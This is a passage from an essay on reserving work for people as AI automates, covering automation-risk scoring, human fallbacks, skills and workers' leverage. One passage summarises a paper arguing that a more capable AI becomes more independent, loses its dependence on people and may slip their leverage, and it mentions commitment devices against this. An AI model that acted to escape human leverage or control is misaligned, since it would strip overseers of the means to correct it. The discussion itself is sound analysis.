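| 4. Regulation | Risk below 0.70 | AI acts, a person supervises |
| 5. Trust | Risk below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Final check | Weighted average below 0.60 | AI acts, a person supervises |

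The final check catches roles that come close to failing several gates. A role that scored 0.65 on all four risks would pass every gate but fail the average. If a role passes everything, the firm automates it and reviews the decision every three months.

One of their examples is incident triage, the job of deciding what to deal with first when a firm's live systems break. Automating it would halve the cost, so it passes the first gate. Most of the knowledge involved can be written down, so it scores 0.08 on the second and passes again. At the third gate the score is

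0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation = 0.82

and the role fails. *Recovery* is almost 1, because there is no manual backup and the firm can tolerate only an hour's downtime. *Correlation* is 1, because five automated systems depend on the role. That leaves about 0.5 for *adversarial*, which covers new kinds of threat and how often cases go up to a human. The firm therefore keeps the person, records its reasons and reviews the decision every year. Adding a manual backup would lower the score only to about 0.72, which still fails. The verdict seems right, since the AI agents that Clark and colleagues tested on broken services did worst when the fault was unfamiliar.

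But one of the inputs, whether a role catches new threats, appears to be scored backwards. A role that catches them today gets 0.2 and a role that doesn't gets 0.8, so catching new threats makes a person easier to replace. If the published score assumes that the triage staff don't catch new threats, crediting them with doing so would lower it to about 0.65, and the role would pass the gate. This scoring would make sense if the question were about the AI, but Rodríguez Arias and colleagues define it by what the role does now.

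They also worry that a firm could automate a whole process one safe step at a time. The protocol gives a warning when machines do at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, unless the law requires a human at one of the remaining steps. In a loan application with five steps of equal length, machines do 80% of the process if a person supervises the underwriting and machines do the rest. The warning appears if the bank keeps that person by choice, but not if consumer-credit law requires it. The reason seems to be that a bank can drop a voluntary safeguard whenever it wants to save money. But a legal requirement doesn't guarantee that the supervisor could process a loan herself if the machines failed.

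Nobody knows yet whether the protocol works. The weights and thresholds come from discussions inside the laboratory, the examples are stylised, and a comparison with past decisions has not produced results. Two analysts might also score the same role differently. A firm that wanted to automate triage could raise the threshold by 18%, although the protocol would record who approved the change.

The protocol covers fallbacks and skills but gives no weight to workers' leverage. A bank that feared a strike would probably see its staff's leverage as a reason to automate.

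### When machines are safer

Reserving work for people costs money, and where machines are safer it may also lead to more deaths. Suppose doctors make a fatal mistake in 10 of every million treatments and a machine does so in 4. In a country with five million treatments a year, reserving them all for doctors would result in 30 more deaths a year than using the machine.

Keeping doctors in practice would cause far fewer deaths. If they did 2% of the treatments, there would be about three extra deaths every five years. Suppose also that the machine breaks down badly once in twenty years, and that 100 patients would then die if the doctors were out of practice, but only 20 if they were not. The practice would save an average of four lives a year. On these numbers, keeping doctors as a fallback is still justified despite the objection, and it also preserves their skills. Patients in the 2% might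 still object, though practising on simulators could reduce their number. If breakdowns were much rarer or milder, keeping doctors in practice would no longer be worth the extra deaths.

Leverage is the weakest reason for keeping doctors necessary. Doctors would have leverage only if hospitals could not manage without them, and that dependence would bring back most of the 30 deaths. It would be better to preserve leverage by reserving for people the functions where slower or clumsier work does little harm, such as approving a new data centre.

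### When rivals automate

A firm that reserves work for people pays for it while its rivals do not, as when a supplier keeps checking orders after her competitor has stopped. Despite this pressure, firms are most likely to keep people as a fallback for when the machines fail, because a firm benefits from being able to work through its own outages. But most of the harm from a blackout falls on customers, so regulators may have to require more backup than a power company would choose. Skills are harder to protect because a worker can take her training to a competitor, and no firm will preserve its workers' leverage over it out of self-interest.

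An agreement that also binds rivals could protect all three aims. The dockworkers' contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping line cannot avoid it by switching to a nearby US port, though it could use a Canadian one.

Armies have the same problem with higher stakes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper. It argues for agreements that keep people in control on both sides, even if their forces become less efficient. Each side could accept this without trusting the other's officers, as long as it thought them less dangerous than weapons with no human compassion behind them. Such agreements would be hard to verify, because an officer who approves every target in two seconds looks much the same from abroad as software that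 approves them by itself.

### When only the law creates the need

In 1951, Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own petrol, so filling stations needed attendants to do a job that drivers could do themselves. In 2023, the legislature allowed self-service at up to half of a station's pumps, which removed much of the need for attendants without any new technology.

A need that exists only by law gives people little leverage over whoever can repeal the law. In Emerson's terms, the law stops the employer from using its alternatives but doesn't remove them. The telephone operators' strike threat was worth $300 million because replacing them took 30 days. If machines could already do the whole job but the law forbade using them, and the legislature could suspend that law in three days, the threat would be worth $30 million.

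*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI itself, that only the people who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage over it. A law reserving a task for people would give them leverage only if the AI obeyed it, and an AI that reliably obeyed the law would already be less of a threat. This argument depends on the assumption that a more capable AI becomes more independent and has less to lose from a conflict. If that assumption is wrong, people's leverage might last longer.

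The objection is weaker when the leverage is over an employer. A telephone company can't repeal a law, so its operators would keep their leverage until the company persuaded the legislature to repeal it. That takes time and happens in public, where the operators can vote and campaign too. Such a law gives citizens much less leverage over the state, which can repeal it, particularly if the state no longer needs them for anything else.

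Designers could make a legal need for people harder to remove by building it into the equipment. Parliament might repeal a rule in an afternoon, but if every substation had switches that only a human hand could turn, replacing them might take years. The paper on mutualism recommends building similar devices, which would commit AI to future terms, while people can still halt the move to more independent systems. Such devices would keep people necessary for longer, but not permanently.

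This objection hardly applies to fallbacks and skills. A crew that can close a breaker by hand can do so whether the company employs it by choice or because a regulator requires it to. If the legislature repealed the rule, the company might dismiss the crew, but its members would not immediately forget how to do the work.

If Sienicki and Sienicki are right that the danger is permanently losing the means to revise what people have delegated, the power to change a system's objectives, its rules and who is in charge of it is worth reserving for people, while filling cars with petrol is not. That power still depends on people doing more routine work. The town in the waterworks example could end its contract cheaply only while its engineers could still run the pumps by hand.
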